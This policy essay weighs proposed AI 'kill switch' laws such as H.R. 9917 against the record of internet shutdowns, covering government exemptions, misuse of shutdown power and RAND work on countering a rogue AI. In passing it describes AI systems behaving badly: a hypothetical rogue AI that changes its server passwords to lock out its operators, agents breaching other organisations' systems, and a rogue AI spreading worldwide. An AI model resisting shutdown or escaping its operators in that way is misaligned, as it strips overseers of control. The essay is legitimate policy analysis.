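An AI emergency may be over before any official signs an order. SC Media's commentary *A ‘kill switch’ law only makes sense for a worst-case scenario* says, "By the time anyone reaches for a kill switch, the model has already acted," and favors limiting what agents can access beforehand. Under H.R. 9917, the homeland security secretary would have to make a finding and consult two other officials. OpenAI's own procedure is quicker. Axios reports that after an alert, the company's responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

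OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If that's right, the team would have had time to prevent the breach, but the government probably wouldn't have known about the problem.

A government order is more useful when a company could stop its system but refuses, perhaps because it disagrees about the danger. That kind of dispute often leaves at least an hour or two to see a judge. The usual reason for leaving judges out is the need for speed, and that reason is weaker in some of the cases where the government's power would add the most.

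Some evidence suggests that the missing element is legal authority. According to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, Oren Perez's September 2026 paper *The Law of Stop* analyzed 1,213 of the 1,400 AI incidents he collected. About 80% had no usable way to stop the system, and in four out of five of those, or roughly 780 incidents, the missing element was legal, not technical. However, few of these can have been emergencies on the scale H.R. 9917 is meant for, and a court injunction could fill many of the same legal gaps as a minister's order.

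The case for shutdown authority is clearer for AI because the effects of a shutdown are easier to reverse. A company can restart a model from its stored weights, and most of what Fable's users lost in 18 days was probably recoverable. Governments can switch a network back on just as easily, but that doesn't give people back an election or protest they missed. An AI attack on a power grid could also do permanent harm, so waiting for proof may do more harm than a mistaken stop. This is a good reason to allow short orders on incomplete evidence, but not to leave them in force once there has been time to check.

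AI shutdowns are also easier to rehearse. A company can practise on a copy of its model that no customer is using, but a government can't test a nationwide blackout without cutting people off. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a shutdown requirement in 2024, but on 18 September 2026 he issued an executive order asking for recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms. Financial Express reports that the order calls for independent, continuing checks that the mechanisms work.

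Unlike a telephone exchange, an AI system might also resist being shut down. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an imaginary rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its operators. A shutdown order to those operators would achieve little, even if it had a sound legal basis.

### The government's own models

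Iran's officials kept their internet connections while the public lost access, and a government could similarly keep AI for its own use. It might order a company to stop serving the public but continue serving the army, or shut down a commercial model while running another on its own machines. The definitions in H.R. 9917 cover companies with large revenues from their models, so a model an agency built and ran for itself would probably fall outside them. The draft also doesn't appear to require government users to lose access when everyone else does.

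Governments already use AI for work they would want to continue. In an interview with Persuasion, an online magazine, the AI policy analyst Dean Ball says that Anthropic and the Pentagon signed a contract in June 2024 to use Claude in classified work, including intelligence analysis and active combat operations. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that states have repeatedly taken control of powerful technologies, such as missiles and supercomputers, and deployed them themselves. He expects similar pressure for states to take control of frontier AI.

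There is a reasonable case for an exemption, because a country under attack by a foreign power using AI would be foolish to disable the models its own defenders are using. The partial return of Mythos 5 in June roughly followed this logic, since its approved users included organisations that repair software flaws.

But the exemption makes sense only for some dangers. If the government is worried that criminals or spies will misuse a model, it can reasonably limit access to people it trusts. A model that hides its actions or ignores instructions is at least as dangerous inside a ministry, where it may have access to secrets or weapons. An official who shuts down such a model for the public but keeps using it either doesn't believe the stated reason or is taking a serious risk. Requiring every shutdown order to list the exempt users and explain why the danger doesn't apply to them would expose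 that contradiction. Some of the list might have to stay secret, but a judge could still read it.

The state is also a customer of AI companies, which gives it another reason to misuse shutdown authority. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* quotes a critic who summed up the government's message during the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic as "do business on our terms, or we will end your business". He was discussing the threat to designate the company a supply-chain risk, but a shutdown order would be an even stronger threat. Telecoms companies have faced similar pressure, since the governments that order shutdowns also issue their licences.

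### The cost of having no power

Congress never passed the kill-switch bills of 2009 to 2011, and no public evidence suggests that the country suffered much as a result. Thierer and those who agree with him could reasonably expect that going without a similar law for AI would also do little harm.

Sulmeyer's *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (RAND, 2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, and identifies three characteristics that have mostly confined them to tactical uses. AI is likely to change all three, though not equally. If Sulmeyer is right, the quiet years since 2011 partly reflect what attackers weren't able to do, so they are weaker evidence of what will happen when AI does more of the work.

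OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that their models got into other organisations' systems during tests. These incidents make a serious attack easier to imagine, but the companies seem to have dealt with them without a government order. The incidents are better evidence for requiring every developer to have a working way to shut down its models than for giving a minister the power to order a shutdown.

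The disagreement can be put as a rough inequality. A shutdown power is worth having if

*p × s × H > m × C*

where *p* is the yearly chance of an AI emergency that a company can't or won't stop without an order, *s* is the chance that the order works, *H* is the harm it would then prevent, *m* is the expected number of wrongful orders a year, and *C* is the harm each one does.

Suppose officials issue one wrongful order every five years, each costing $1 billion, or $200 million a year on average. If an order has a 20% chance of preventing a $100 billion disaster, the power's expected benefit exceeds that cost only when the chance of such an emergency is above 1% a year. These numbers are invented, and a dollar figure for *C* leaves out the harm of a government silencing its opponents. But the example shows where the two sides differ. Lieu emphasises how large *H* could be, while Thierer thinks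 *s* is tiny and *m* is not.

Internet shutdowns provide decent evidence on *m*, at least for governments with few restraints, some on *C*, and almost none on *p*, *s* or *H*. A legislature can't settle those last three by studying shutdowns such as Kashmir's, but it can lower *m* and *C* with better safeguards, whatever it believes about them.

### When stopping an AI means stopping the internet

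*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND paper, connects the two powers. Vermeer assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world or is about to, and that it poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. He then considers what the United States could do alone, at short notice and with global reach.

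Vermeer thinks shutting down the internet could make it harder for the AI to spread and coordinate. This option would involve manipulating routing protocols, disrupting the domain name system, or physically disconnecting important infrastructure, as in ordinary shutdowns. But he finds formidable technical and logistical barriers, and says the internet has too many alternative routes in too many countries for a shutdown to be fully effective. It would also severely disrupt services people need. Gabon could take most of its own addresses offline in 2019 because it controlled its gateways, but no government controls the gateways of every country.

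The alternatives are worse or less certain. Nuclear explosions high above the Earth could destroy electronics on the ground with electromagnetic pulses. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and ordinary buildings might protect much of the equipment inside. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike. The other option is to release specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue AI. Vermeer considers this speculative and thinks those programs could also get out of control.

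Vermeer says that a pulse attack would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. The same test should apply to an internet shutdown. Engineers would need networks to find infected machines, share repairs and restart power stations, while an AI with copies already in many data centres might keep working inside them. Governments have faced a mild form of this problem before, as when Egypt's shutdown disconnected some government offices.

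He concludes that no existing tool is likely to be reliable, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre. Vermeer told USA Today that stopping an AI inside a single building "could be trivially easy", because somebody could unplug it.

The difference between those two situations is the best argument for some kind of early shutdown power. While a dangerous system runs only on its developer's servers, a shutdown order affects one company and its customers. Once the system has spread, the government may be left with only measures that harm everyone and might not work. A power over hosted models is therefore useful mainly before anyone can be sure it is needed, which is when mistaken orders are most likely.

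Officials would also have to know which system to stop. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants acted as the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need in shaping the international response was working out who was responsible. A government doesn't need to know this to shut down a whole network, because the shutdown cuts off everybody. But if it can't tell which company's model is involved in an attack, it might be tempted to stop them all.

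H.R. 9917 doesn't help once the problem has moved from AI companies to networks. An American president who wanted to disconnect parts of the internet to contain an AI would probably look to section 706, and lawyers would have to decide whether an attack by a computer program counts as a threat of war. Congress could reasonably settle that question and limit the section 706 power while it considers the AI bill.

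### What carries over

The lessons about officials apply fully to AI, because they depend on the incentives of whoever signs the order, not on what the order switches off. Officials interpret vague triggers broadly, renew orders that were meant to be temporary, and avoid publishing their reasons unless they are required to. An AI shutdown power would also pass to whoever next controls the government, as Myanmar's power over networks did, and that person might be able to use it to cut off customers in every country. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) argues that it is dangerously unclear who would give the order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Internet shutdown laws have often left the same things vague.

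The warning about building shutdown capability applies only partly to frontier AI. Filtering equipment gave governments a new power, whereas the operator of a hosted model can already switch it off. Requiring operators to maintain that ability adds little danger. Remote switches in data centres, revocable chip licences and lists of users for companies to suspend would add much more, and deserve the same suspicion as filtering equipment.

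The economic comparison also holds only in part. Financial losses rarely stopped governments from cutting off networks, and they may do even less to deter an order against one AI model when users can switch to another. But litigation might restrain an AI shutdown power somewhat better than it restrained internet shutdowns, because Anthropic had the resources to fight the Pentagon in two courts and a shopkeeper in Kashmir had no such resources.

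The findings on whether internet shutdowns work barely apply to AI. Research on protests in India or Myanmar doesn't show whether stopping a model would end a cyberattack, because protesters can find other ways to organise, while a program can't run without hardware. The UN human rights office's advice against blanket shutdowns doesn't directly apply to shutting down a single model either, but it would be relevant to an order covering every frontier model, or the data centres that also run other services.
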